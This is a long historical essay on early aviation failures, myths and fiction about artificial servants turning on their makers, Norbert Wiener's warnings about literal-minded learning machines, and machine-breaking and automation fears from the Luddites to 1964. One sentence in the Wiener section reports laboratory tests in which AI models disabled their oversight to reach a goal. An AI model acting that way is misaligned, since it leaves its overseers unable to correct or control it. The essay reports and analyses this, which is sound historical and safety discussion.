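Some scientists were as confident as the newspaper. The astronomer Simon Newcomb believed he had virtually demonstrated that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled the claim a few years later, when a pilot had just flown between St. Louis and New York.

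Earlier enthusiasts had helped create this scepticism. Wright and Wright recall that hopes were high for a time between 1885 and 1900. But during those years the inventor Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, a machine built for the French government failed, and Lilienthal and another glider pilot, Percy Pilcher, died. By the end of the period the public classed believers in flight with inventors of perpetual motion machines.

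### What the Wright brothers did differently

Lilienthal's death revived the Wrights' childhood interest in flying, and in 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian, Langley's institution, for information. When Octave Chanute, an older glider builder, introduced Wilbur's 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he said engineers had long thought the motor's weight was the main obstacle to flight. Wilbur disagreed, arguing that builders already had usable wings and engines but lacked a way to balance and steer. In 1893 an 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground but then had an accident because its operators could not control it.

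The Wright brothers began with control. Lilienthal had balanced his gliders by shifting his body, which the Wrights thought inferior and potentially fatal, according to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*. A pilot can shift only a limited weight a limited distance, while the force of a gust increases with wing size and wind speed. The Wrights instead let the pilot twist the wings so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The wind then supplied the correcting force, which grew with the disturbance. A movable surface in front controlled climbing and diving.

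The Wright brothers next needed practice, so in 1900 they took a glider to Kitty Hawk, on the windy coast of North Carolina. They planned to fly it for hours on a rope, like a kite with a man aboard, but the wings produced too little lift, and they ended the season with about two minutes of gliding. In 1901 they returned with nearly twice the wing area, but the lift was still only about a third of what they had calculated.

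The calculation used a standard formula:

lift = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

Here *S* is the wing area in square feet and *V* is the wind speed in miles an hour. Smeaton's coefficient, *k*, gives the pressure of the wind on a flat surface facing it. *C* comes from Lilienthal's table and gives the fraction of that pressure that a curved wing receives at a given angle. For 308 square feet of wing in a 17-mile-an-hour wind, with *k* at 0.005 and Lilienthal's value of 0.545 for an angle of three degrees, the formula gives a lift of about 243 pounds. The glider and its pilot together weighed 240 pounds. In practice, such a wind would not hold up even the glider alone, which weighed 100 pounds.

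Wilbur eventually blamed several errors. The Wrights' wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, Smeaton's coefficient was at least 20% too large, and Lilienthal's figure for that angle was nearly 50% above their own new measurements. With these corrections, the formula gives roughly 100 pounds of lift, even before allowing for the lift lost by stacking one wing above the other. The Wrights' measurements still supported Lilienthal's broader claim that curved wings work better than flat ones.

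The Wright brothers stopped trusting other people's figures and built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan to blow air over small model wings. They measured nearly 50 shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees. A square plate seemed to receive more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, which contradicted all their predecessors. To check this, they made a weather vane that would swing away from the wind if the result was correct, and it did.

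The Wright brothers' glider was still hard to control. When the pilot twisted the wings, it sometimes turned the wrong way, because the wing at the steeper angle met more resistance and slowed down. A fixed upright tail made the machine "absolutely dangerous", so a tail alone might not have saved Eilmer. The brothers solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the wings. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, some against a wind of 36 miles an hour.

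The Wright brothers added an engine only at this stage. They built it themselves, and it produced about 12 horsepower, less than a quarter of the power of Langley's engine. On 14 December 1903 Wilbur climbed too steeply, stalled and came down after three and a half seconds, with minor damage to the aircraft. Three days later Orville flew for 12 seconds, and Wilbur covered 852 feet in 59 seconds on the last of the day's four flights.

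In January 1904, three weeks after the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk, Major Macomb wrote that a machine of practical use still seemed to be years of work away. He was about right. During 1904 the Wrights' machine would sometimes roll over in a turn whatever the pilot did, and they did not fully fix this until the end of September 1905.

The Wright brothers were not especially cautious. Wilbur said that anyone who wanted perfect safety would do well to "sit on a fence and watch the birds". But they flew low over sand and put the motor to one side of the pilot so that it would not land on him in a crash.

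### When a crash can teach the next flyer

The flights of December 1903 proved that the earlier failures had not shown flight to be impossible, but they did not justify the earlier attempts. Manly could easily have drowned nine days before the Wrights flew, and their success at Kitty Hawk would not have changed the fact that his machine was badly prepared.

The Wrights could learn from Lilienthal because his crash killed only him and he left published figures they could test. Learning from a crash requires evidence as well as survivors. Everyone survived Langley's December crash, but it left much less to learn from because it was too dark for the official photographer and the tugboat crew broke the frame in two while trying to tow it.

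This way of learning fails when the harm reaches the people who would learn from it. Lilienthal had already begun to sell gliders, and an American physicist who wanted one had arranged to visit on the weekend of the crash but could not come. More customers would have meant more deaths, but plenty of people would still have been left to improve the design. Some speakers in *Why They Disagree* fear that an AI failure could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. The breach of Hugging Face was not such a disaster, and investigators have been able to study it.

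Delayed harm is also a problem. Eilmer knew within moments that something was wrong with his wings, but a product that harms people after twenty years may be in millions of homes before anyone connects it to the harm.

Small trials can also mislead people about large ones. Langley flew a quarter-size model of the Aerodrome in August 1903, and Macomb reported that the tests had proved that the principles and calculations behind the full-size machine were correct.

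## Made beings that turn on their makers, from Talos to R.U.R.

For nearly three thousand years, people have told stories about made things that do harm while they are working, unlike Lilienthal's glider and Langley's Aerodrome, which did harm when they stopped working. Most of these made things are servants of some kind. Few of the stories end with the servant destroying its builder, though people tend to remember them that way, and the cause of the disaster is different almost every time.

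### Talos, Pandora and the golden servants

In Homer's *Iliad*, Hephaestus, the lame god of metalworking, builds golden handmaidens to help him in his forge. They have "understanding in their hearts" as well as speech and strength. Cave and Dihal call this arguably the oldest known story of anything like AI, and in it nothing goes wrong with the handmaidens.

On Zeus's orders, Hephaestus also builds Talos, a bronze giant who guards Crete. The classicist Adrienne Mayor describes him in the World Economic Forum's *This is what the ancient Greeks had to say about robotics and AI*. Talos marches round the island three times a day and hurls boulders at enemy ships. A tube from his head to his foot carries ichor, the blood of the gods, and a bolt at the ankle keeps it in.

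Ancient sources disagree about how Talos dies. In Mayor's account, the sorceress Medea removes the bolt. Baines (2024) describes vase paintings in which the hero Jason loosens it, and another version in which Talos is a survivor from an age when giants were born from trees, and not entirely a machine. In each version, his enemies kill him, and he never disobeys anyone on Crete.

Zeus wants to punish human beings for accepting fire from Prometheus, so he has Hephaestus make a beautiful woman, Pandora, and sends her to earth with a sealed jar of miseries. The World Economic Forum's *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI* describes her as an android with a single mission, to enter a household and open the jar. Prometheus, whose name means "foresight", warns his brother Epimetheus not to accept her, but Epimetheus takes her in. Pandora does exactly what Zeus intended, so the harm does not come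 from a malfunction.

Mayor concludes that "not one of those myths has a good ending" once the artificial beings reach earth. In *Ancient Automatons, Modern Worries*, Foreman argues instead that the Greeks "saw nothing to fear from artificial life" and that only modern people have worried about the consequences. She writes that stopping one of Hephaestus's machines was as simple as removing the plug.

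Pandora is hard to reconcile with Foreman's claim, unless she doesn't count as artificial life. She may not, since Hesiod, the poet who first tells her story, makes her the ancestor of all women, which would be odd for a machine. Talos gives Foreman better support. The Cretan city of Phaistos put him on its coins in the fourth century BCE, and a city is unlikely to choose something it dreads as its emblem. But her point about the plug is less comforting than it sounds, because visitors pulled it, which means that strangers could disable the island's guard.

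Mayor and Foreman are talking about different fears. The Greeks could imagine someone else using an artificial being as a weapon, but the made being doesn't rebel against Hephaestus or Zeus in any of these three stories.

In some later European tales, people attack the machine. Cave and Dihal mention rumours that the medieval scholars Roger Bacon and Albertus Magnus each made a bronze head that could answer any question. In the end the head is destroyed, sometimes by people who mistrust it. After the philosopher René Descartes died in 1650, another tale, probably untrue, began to circulate that he had taken a clockwork copy of his dead daughter on a voyage to Sweden. The sailors forced open its trunk and threw it overboard, although it had only sat up.

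### The golem before and after Prague

In Jewish tradition, a golem is a figure of clay or dust that a learned man brings to life. The Talmud contains an early account of such a being, only a few lines long. As translated in the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that a colleague must have made the man and tells him to return to his dust. The man does no harm, and his only defect is that he cannot speak.

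Mystics in medieval Germany tried to make golems by combining the letters of the Hebrew alphabet with those of God's name. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem*, they wanted to come closer to God and cared more about the procedure than about any use the golem might have. The danger at this stage lay in performing the rite badly, and their instructions warn that small errors can have grave consequences.

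In Poland, the golem became a dangerous servant. In a letter of 1674, the Christian author Christoph Arnold reported a story that Polish Jews told about a Rabbi Eliyahu, who made a golem to do his housework and wrote the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. Erasing the first letter would leave the word for "dead" and stop the golem. But it kept growing until the rabbi could no longer reach its forehead. He told it to take off his boots, and when it bent down he erased the letter. It turned back into clay, and the weight crushed him. The golem had obeyed every order, and the rabbi died because he waited too long to stop it.

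The better-known golem of Prague belongs to Rabbi Judah Loew, a real scholar who died in 1609. The University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits* recounts a version in which a busy rabbi needs someone to chop wood, fetch water and sweep. He brings a clay man to life with a slip of paper bearing the name of God, and removes it every Sabbath. One week he forgets, or is late, and the golem goes into a frenzy. The rabbi has to trick it to get the paper out, and he promises never to make another golem.

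This story is much younger than its setting. Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace the earliest known version to a novel that Seligmann Kohn published in 1834, 16 years after *Frankenstein*. Their earlier article, *How the Golem Came to Prague* (2013), follows the golem legend from a brief report by the folklorist Jakob Grimm in 1808, through versions not set in any particular place, to the one Leopold Weisel published in 1847, which became the standard.

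*The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* (Leiman, 2010) gives good reasons to doubt that an older oral tradition about Loew's golem went unrecorded. Loew wrote a great deal but never mentioned a golem, and neither did his epitaph or anyone who knew him. The most telling omission is in a 1780 sermon by Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a scholar born in Prague. Weil believed in golems and listed famous ones, including one made by an earlier Prague rabbi, but he left out Loew's.

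The legend seems old largely because of a 1909 book by Yudel Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi who said he had obtained a manuscript by Loew's son-in-law. Leiman treats the book as a literary hoax. Rosenberg's golem protects the Jews of Prague from the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes, and it never kills anyone. Gurley links this change to a new need for a protector in the early twentieth century. The change probably began a little earlier, since the golem in an 1890 story by I. L. Peretz also defends the ghetto, though it then flies into a rage and starts uprooting trees.

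Gurley thinks the early Prague stories were about authority. A rabbi uses God's name, which is forbidden, and imitates divine creation, and his community suffers for his overreach. Because the story is about a religious leader, this reading fits it better than one about machinery. The rampage in Prague is therefore a weak example of centuries-old wisdom about technology, although the Polish tale shows that by 1674 people were worrying about a servant too strong for its owner.

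### A broom that will not stop

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a sorcerer goes out and leaves his apprentice to fetch water. The boy remembers enough of a spell to make a broom do it for him. The broom quickly fills the tub, but the boy has forgotten the words that stop the broom. He splits it with an axe, and both halves get up and carry water. He is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes back and ends the spell with a command.

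The broom follows the boy's orders without malice, and the sorcerer uses the same magic safely. The boy loses control because, in his enthusiasm, he learned how to start the broom before he learned how to stop it. His attempt at an emergency stop doubles the flow of water, which is a good reason to test such measures in advance. He survives only because someone more skilled is on the way home, and no such person exists for a technology that is new to everyone.

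### Frankenstein's neglected creature

Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) replaces magic with science. Its creature receives life "according to natural laws", as Daily Philosophy's *History of Robots* puts it, so in principle another scientist could repeat the work. Victor Frankenstein, a student, wants knowledge and glory and imagines a new species that will bless him as its creator. When the creature opens his eyes, Victor finds him hideous and runs out of the room.

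The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family in their cottage. When he shows himself, they drive him out with blows. He saves a girl from drowning, and the man with her shoots him. He begins to kill only after this, starting with Victor's young brother. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor, and he asks for a companion of his own kind, promising that they will leave Europe for good.

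Victor agrees and almost finishes the second creature, but then he fears that the pair could have children and that "a race of devils" might put the whole human species in danger. He tears the unfinished body apart, and the creature takes revenge by murdering Victor's closest friend and his bride. Because Victor destroyed the second creature, Shelley's characters never learn whether his fear for humanity was justified.

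Readers often take *Frankenstein* as a warning against science. Victor partly supports that view on his deathbed when he advises the explorer Robert Walton to avoid ambition, but he immediately adds that "another may succeed" where he failed. The creature blames neglect. He is pleading his own case, and he murders people who never hurt him, but before he kills anyone, Victor abandons him, the cottagers beat him and a stranger shoots him. On this reading, Victor's great mistake was abandoning the creature, and the remedy would be to care for him once he was alive rather than to forbid making him.

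### Rossum's robots

In *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, a company, its many customers and several well-meaning people together bring about the disaster. Jordan, in *The first 'robots' were made of flesh and bone*, describes Čapek as appalled by the carnage that mechanical and chemical weapons had caused, and connects the word "robot" with the oppression of workers. The Rossum factory makes its robots from an artificial living substance rather than metal, and they look so human that a visitor, Helena Glory, mistakes them for people and the managers for robots.

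Stepney (2019) recounts the play's history of the factory, which came from the work of two inventors with different aims. Old Rossum spends several years trying to make an artificial dog and ten more trying to make an artificial man, and fails at both. His nephew, an engineer, studies anatomy for himself, simplifies the design and begins mass production. The factory's director, Harry Domin, says that the old man knew nothing about industry and belonged in a university.

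In a 1935 interview cited in the Czech Center's *Robots and Golems, Oh My!*, Čapek called the robot a golem in modern form. According to other accounts, he denied using the golem as a model, so he may have noticed the likeness only afterwards. Murasov (2006), in *Die Entstehung des neuen Menschen aus dem Geiste der Automation*, finds more traces of the legend in the play: the robots have no sex, they come from a shapeless jelly that recalls the golem's clay, and the factory's early models were clumsy giants. Golem stories were certainly circulating at the time, since Paul Wegener's third golem film came out in the same year as the play.

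But a rabbi can stop his one golem by taking out the slip of paper. The Rossum company has sold robots all over the world, for labour and for war, and has no similar way to stop them. Murasov points out that humans regain power over the creature in the golem tales, while Čapek's robots win.

The company's motive is commercial. A robot is a cheap worker who wants nothing, and every employer who buys one puts pressure on the others to do the same. But Domin hopes robots will make goods so plentiful that nobody will have to be poor or work again. His commercial manager, Busman, says that demand, rather than the managers, determined how many robots the company made. He has a point, since customers still want more robots by the time the managers have reason to stop making them.

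*R.U.R.* is the first of these stories in which replacement is literal, and it includes all three kinds. Robots take over the work, so people have nothing to do. Births fall around the world, and Jerz writes in *RUR* that mechanization has by then made mankind superfluous. Humanity might have died out slowly even if the robots had stayed obedient. Then a robot issues a manifesto that orders the others to exterminate the human race and ends "Work must not cease!" They kill everyone at the factory except Alquist, the one manager who still works with his hands.

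Helena tries to prevent this by burning old Rossum's formula so that nobody can make any more robots, without knowing how serious the threat is. This makes things worse, because Domin had been counting on trading the formula for the lives of the people in the factory. The robots also can't reproduce without it, so they order Alquist to rediscover the secret by experimenting on living robots, but he cannot do it. In the last scene two robots, Primus and another Helena, each offer to die in the other's place, and Alquist lets them go and reads aloud from the Book of Genesis. He believes that life will continue without humans.

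In *R.U.R.*, the company's physiologist alters some of the robots at Helena's urging to make them more like people, and one of these leads the revolt. Her kindness would then be the cause. Busman objects that only a few hundred of the millions of robots were altered. If he is right, the company's mistake was to put so many strong and tireless workers everywhere that a handful of rebels could start a worldwide revolt.

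| Story | Maker's motive | Cause of the disaster | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden servants | Help in the forge | No disaster | Nobody |
| Talos | Defence of Crete | Enemies open his ankle | Talos |
| Pandora | Punishment | Her maker's malice | Humanity |
| Polish golem | Housework | Owner waits too long to stop it | The rabbi |
| Golem of Prague | Housework | Owner forgets to stop it | The community, at least potentially |
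| Sorcerer's apprentice | Avoiding a chore | Owner does not know how to stop it | The apprentice, nearly |
| *Frankenstein* | Knowledge and glory | Maker abandons the creature | Victor's family and friends, the creature |
| *R.U.R.* | Profit, and an end to labour | Mass production without any means of control | Humanity |

### Asimov's complaint

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov used the name "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that any artificial being will turn on its maker. In the introduction to his collection *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained that the magazines of his youth kept printing stories about robots that destroyed their creators, and he blamed the influence of *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* He thought the plot insulted engineers. People put hilts on knives and insulation on electric wires, so he expected them to build safeguards into robots too.

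Asimov's complaint may be fair to the magazines but is less fair to the two works he blamed. Only in *R.U.R.* do made beings deliberately kill their makers. Victor Frankenstein dies of exhaustion after hunting his creature across the Arctic, and the creature mourns him. Čapek's answer to the question about safeguards was that a company with eager customers may not stop to add them.

Asimov's safeguard was a set of laws built into every robot. A robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either. In his story "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. They give the order casually, and the robot is an expensive model with an unusually strong sense of self-preservation. Because there is danger near the selenium pool, it circles at the distance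 where the rules of obedience and self-preservation balance. The robot does not rebel, but the men nearly die because of how its owners specified its orders and priorities.

### Wiener and the literal-minded machine

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made a technical argument about that problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common reassurance that a machine can do only what people have put into it and must therefore remain under their control. He pointed to a draughts program that learned from its past games and could beat the man who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

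Wiener thought a machine could escape human control through speed alone, even if it was no cleverer than people. Its designers might be able to work out what it was doing, but only after it had finished. He compared this to ataxia, a nervous disease in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they get no information about the position of their limbs. In the same way, people may have a working off switch but not know until too late that they should use it.

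Wiener wrote that the sorcerer's apprentice might have drowned before finding the right spell if he had needed to look it up in his master's library. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

Wiener's other favourite was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple acquire a talisman that grants wishes and ask it for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company is offering them £200 in consolation. Wiener thought learning machines would carry out instructions just as literally. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really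 want. He worried most about war. If a machine learned from war games that defined victory badly, it might sacrifice the country to win on points.

The bottle factory illustrates this better than two of Wiener's fables. In the tale of the fisherman who frees a genie from a jar, the genie has sworn to kill whoever releases him, so the danger is malice. The monkey's paw is also a doubtful case. A merely literal talisman could have produced £200 in many harmless ways, and the holy man who enchanted this one meant to teach people a lesson. A machine has no such intention, but it might still take a harmful route if that route was the easiest and nobody had ruled it out.

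Wiener was also wrong about the golem. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he called the machine the golem's modern counterpart and wrote that Rabbi Loew had persuaded the Emperor Rudolf that he could bring clay to life. There is no evidence that Loew claimed this. The mistake doesn't affect Wiener's argument, which rests on how learning machines work. The laboratory tests in which AI models disabled their oversight to reach a goal fit that argument quite closely.

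Wiener had more to say about owners than most of the storytellers did. He described the "gadget worshiper", who is impatient with unreliable human subordinates and wants the kind of worker Čapek had imagined, one who is efficient and never talks back. Such an owner can also blame the machine for a decision he would rather not answer for. But Wiener saw a contradiction between intelligence and obedience in the perfect servant, as Cave and Dihal later did. He supposed that a clever Greek slave in Rome must often have ended up running his master. Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century that machines might come to dominate people, and Wiener took the prediction more seriously as machines moved from supplying power to making decisions.

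Wiener doubted that standard engineering precautions would be enough. A designer can make a failing pump empty itself instead of exploding because he knows that pumps can explode, but this "failsafe" method is of little use against a danger nobody has recognized. Wiener also did not expect better technology to help by itself. He argued that people had got away with vague ideas of what they wanted partly because they lacked the power to carry them out.

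Wiener preferred to have people check each intermediate result against what they wanted while they could still turn back. He said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric sensors unless it had a handle he could grab when he saw a tree coming. The handle would help only if the car was slow enough for him to use it, the difficulty he had raised in 1960.

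## The Luddites and later fears of mass unemployment

The golden servants and walking statues of Greek legend also gave people a way to imagine work without workers. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BCE, Aristotle imagines tools that do their own work, like the self-moving statues of Daedalus or tripods of Hephaestus. If shuttles could weave without a hand to guide them, he writes in the English version at IntraText, "chief workmen would not want [need] servants, nor masters slaves".

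Aristotle used the self-moving shuttle, a tool nobody had, to explain why a household has slaves, whom he calls living possessions. He was not predicting that anyone would build such a shuttle. He considered the idea only from the master's side and did not ask what the servants would live on once nobody needed them. Most later arguments about machines and jobs are about that question.

### What the Luddites broke

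The English machine-breakers known as Luddites worked in textiles too. In March 1811 framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-powered frames, met in Nottingham to protest about their pay, and that night a crowd broke about sixty frames in the nearby village of Arnold. Attacks continued on and off until 1816 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The attackers signed their threatening letters as Ned Ludd, an apprentice who was said to have smashed a frame in a temper a generation earlier but who probably never existed.

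William Lee invented the stocking frame in 1589, long before the attacks. The knitters earned their living on it and did not want to get rid of it. MIT Technology Review's *Fearsome Machines* (2017), a timeline of ideas about AI, therefore treats "Luddite" as a misnomer for an opponent of technology and describes the attacks as more a class protest than a technological one.

Most knitters rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who supplied the yarn and bought the stockings. The war against Napoleon had cut off exports, and bread was expensive. In this bad market, hosiers lowered the price they paid per pair and hired people who had not served an apprenticeship. Some also had workers knit wide sheets of fabric, which were cut into stocking shapes and sewn. These "cut-ups" were cheap and tended to come apart at the seams, and the knitters thought they were ruining the trade's reputation.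 In one song, the Luddites promised to continue until custom and law secured "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price", meaning stockings knitted to shape and paid for at the customary rate.

The Luddites often smashed the frames of hosiers who had cut pay rates and spared those of hosiers who had not. Trade unions were illegal, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm later called this method "collective bargaining by riot".

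MIT Technology Review's description suits Nottinghamshire much better than Yorkshire. The Yorkshire Luddites were mainly croppers, skilled men who raised the nap on woollen cloth and trimmed it with heavy hand shears. They attacked machines that did this work. A sixteenth-century statute banned one of these machines, the gig mill, and the croppers had asked Parliament to enforce the ban, but Parliament repealed the statute in 1809. In April 1812 about 150 men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where armed defenders drove them off and fatally wounded two. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities at York hanged 17 men the following January for the murder, the attack on the mill and a series of robberies.

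The croppers were right about what the machines would do to them. According to figures quoted in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then, 1,170 of 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. Breaking a stocking frame was already punishable by seven to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and in February 1812 ministers proposed to make it a capital crime. The poet Lord Byron, whose family estate was in Nottinghamshire, opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. He said that one type of frame let a single man do the work of many, and that its cloth was so poor the trade called it "spider work". His point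 about machines replacing workers fit the croppers better than the knitters, who complained mostly about prices, apprenticeships and quality. The bill became law in March. Parliament let the death penalty lapse in 1814 and restored it in 1817, after Luddites wrecked more than fifty machines at John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough.

The name took on a wider meaning much later. In *The Two Cultures* (1959), the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites" because he thought they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution. By then people no longer associated the word with the price of stockings. It is now a common insult for people who dislike gadgets, and some people cite the Luddites as proof that fears about machines are groundless.

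### Ricardo's chapter on machinery

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, at first believed that machinery was good for everyone. He reasoned that if a machine made stockings cheaper, buyers would spend what they saved on something else, and the displaced workers could make that. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and said he had been wrong. He wrote that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

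Ricardo's argument rests on a numerical example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000 a year. He spends his £2,000 profit on himself and uses the remaining £13,000 to pay workers the next year. Then, for one year, he has half of them build a machine.

| | Ordinary year | Year spent building the machine |
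|---|---|---|
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Value of the new machine | – | £7,500 |
| Capitalist's own spending | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left to pay workers next year | £13,000 | £5,500 |

The capitalist is no poorer, because he still has his £2,000 and now owns a machine. But he can spend £7,500 less on labour the following year, so more than half of his workers lose their jobs. Ricardo argued that a country's profits can hold up while its total output falls, and that employers focus on profits.

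The example depends on the capitalist paying for the machine out of the fund for wages. Ricardo accepted that employers usually introduce machines gradually and pay for them from new savings, in which case the harm would be smaller or might not appear. He also opposed discouraging machinery, since capital would then go abroad and take even more jobs with it. So he proved in the chapter that machines can hurt workers as a class, but did not estimate how often they do. In a letter to the economist J. R. McCulloch that June, he wrote that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour", and only people who owned or could hire a machine would be able to consume anything.

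### British wages from 1780 to 1860

Economic historians still dispute whether machines held down British wages in Ricardo's lifetime. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) argued that they did. He named the pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. According to the estimates Allen used, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage, meaning what a wage will buy, rose by only 12%. Real wages did not grow at all in the 30 years from 1800, which include the whole Luddite period. Between 1840 and 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

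Allen explains both phases with one model, in which output depends on land, capital, labour and technology that makes each worker more effective. New technology increased the demand for capital, such as mills and engines, which was scarce. This raised the rate of profit from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the mid-nineteenth. Owners invested part of their profits, and eventually there was enough capital for the new technology and wages began to rise in line with productivity. In this account, the decades of stagnant wages resulted mainly from the process of industrial growth itself, and bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain were secondary causes.

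In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) rejects much of this. He first corrects the arithmetic. Allen's own method gives a 39% rise in output per worker, and Allen's preferred price index gives an 18% rise in real wages. The gap is still large, but much smaller than the one between 46% and 12%.

His more important objection is about prices. Labour's share of national income can be written as

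labour's share = (*w* / *p*) ÷ (*Y* / *L*)

where *w* is the money wage, *p* is the price of what the country produces, *Y* is total output and *L* is the number of workers. Allen had to measure wages against the prices of things workers bought, because he had no good annual series for *p*. The difference matters when the two sets of prices move apart, as they did in these years. Suppose a mill owner pays a weaver the same wage for ten years while the price of cotton cloth halves and the price of bread does not change. The weaver eats no better than before, but each week's wage now costs the owner twice as much cloth.

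With the newer data, Crafts finds that labour's share of income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44.4%. Profits did take a growing share, but mostly at the expense of landlords. Crafts also points out that, judging by earlier experience, such fast population growth should have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, they rose by almost 12%.

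Crafts is probably closer to the truth about shares, because his figure for 1860 is close to an independent estimate of 57.8% for 1856. His correction matters less for weavers, whose living standards depended on what their wages could buy. Other historians are more optimistic about real wages too. Gregory Clark estimates that they rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate a rise of 35%, although Crafts and Allen both doubt Clark's figures.

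Both men also measure averages, so a mechanic who found a trade in 1815 can offset a cropper who lost his that year in a national wage index. Several economists have used the period as a precedent for AI, but Crafts thinks they should look elsewhere. Productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, so no powerful new technology was spreading quickly through the British economy. The period is therefore weak evidence for pessimists, and I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" would be just as far outside the experience that optimists draw on.

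### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Local studies can reveal losses that do not appear in national averages. *Rage against the Machines* (2020), by Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, is a local study of the "Captain Swing" riots, named after another invented leader. From the summer of 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned hayricks, demanded higher wages and smashed threshing machines, which separate grain from straw. Labourers had threshed by hand with flails, one of the few jobs available to them in winter.

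To find out which parishes had threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth searched local newspapers from the previous three decades for advertisements that mentioned them. They then compared these parishes with records of the unrest. About 26% of the parishes with machines had riots, compared with about 14% of those without.

This alone does not prove that the machines caused the riots, because farmers might have bought machines where labourers were already troublesome. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected whether farmers bought machines but was unrelated to the labourers' mood, and chose soil. Early threshing machines worked best on wheat, which grows well on heavy soils. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines, and parishes where soil predicted more machines had more riots. The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work nearby, and stronger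 where landowners had enclosed the common land that poor families used.

Heavy soil might still matter in some other way. Wheat districts need many workers at harvest and few in January, so their labourers may have been poorer in winter with or without machines. But the finding about other work is hard to explain unless jobs were at least part of the grievance. It also helps explain why new machinery causes violence in one place and hardly any trouble in another.

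The courts hanged 19 of the rioters and sentenced about 500 to transportation. Even so, Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the labourers were more successful than the Luddites, because many farmers were slow to bring the machines back.

### Keynes and the automation scare

By 1930 British workers were far richer than their great-grandparents, but the Depression had revived the fear of machines. In his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of a new disease, "technological unemployment", which he blamed on people finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it.

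Keynes was not very worried about technological unemployment, which he called "a temporary phase of maladjustment", because he expected the discovery of new uses for labour to catch up with the discovery of ways to save it. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and people might work fifteen hours a week. With four years to go, he looks right about living standards and badly wrong about hours. People have taken most of the gain as goods and services, many of which did not exist in 1930, and providing them requires workers. Keynes therefore underestimated the new uses for labour, which supports his optimism about jobs.

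In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", their word for the combination of computers and automatic machinery. They believed cybernation was producing "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor". Since most people got their income from a job, a society that needed few workers would have plenty of goods but no way to distribute them. The group proposed that the government guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked.

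Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress the same year. Its members included the economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther, and its report of February 1966 was in effect a reply to the claim that cybernation was transforming the economy. If that were so, output per hour of work should have been rising sharply. The commission found that it had grown by about 2% a year in the decades before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2% a year since, too small an increase to indicate a transformation. The commission attributed continued high unemployment to total spending growing too slowly, and concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

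Events soon supported the commission's view. US unemployment fell from 5.7% in 1963 to 3.8% in 1966, after a tax cut and as the Vietnam War increased demand. The computers of 1964 could not do most of what the memorandum assumed they could.

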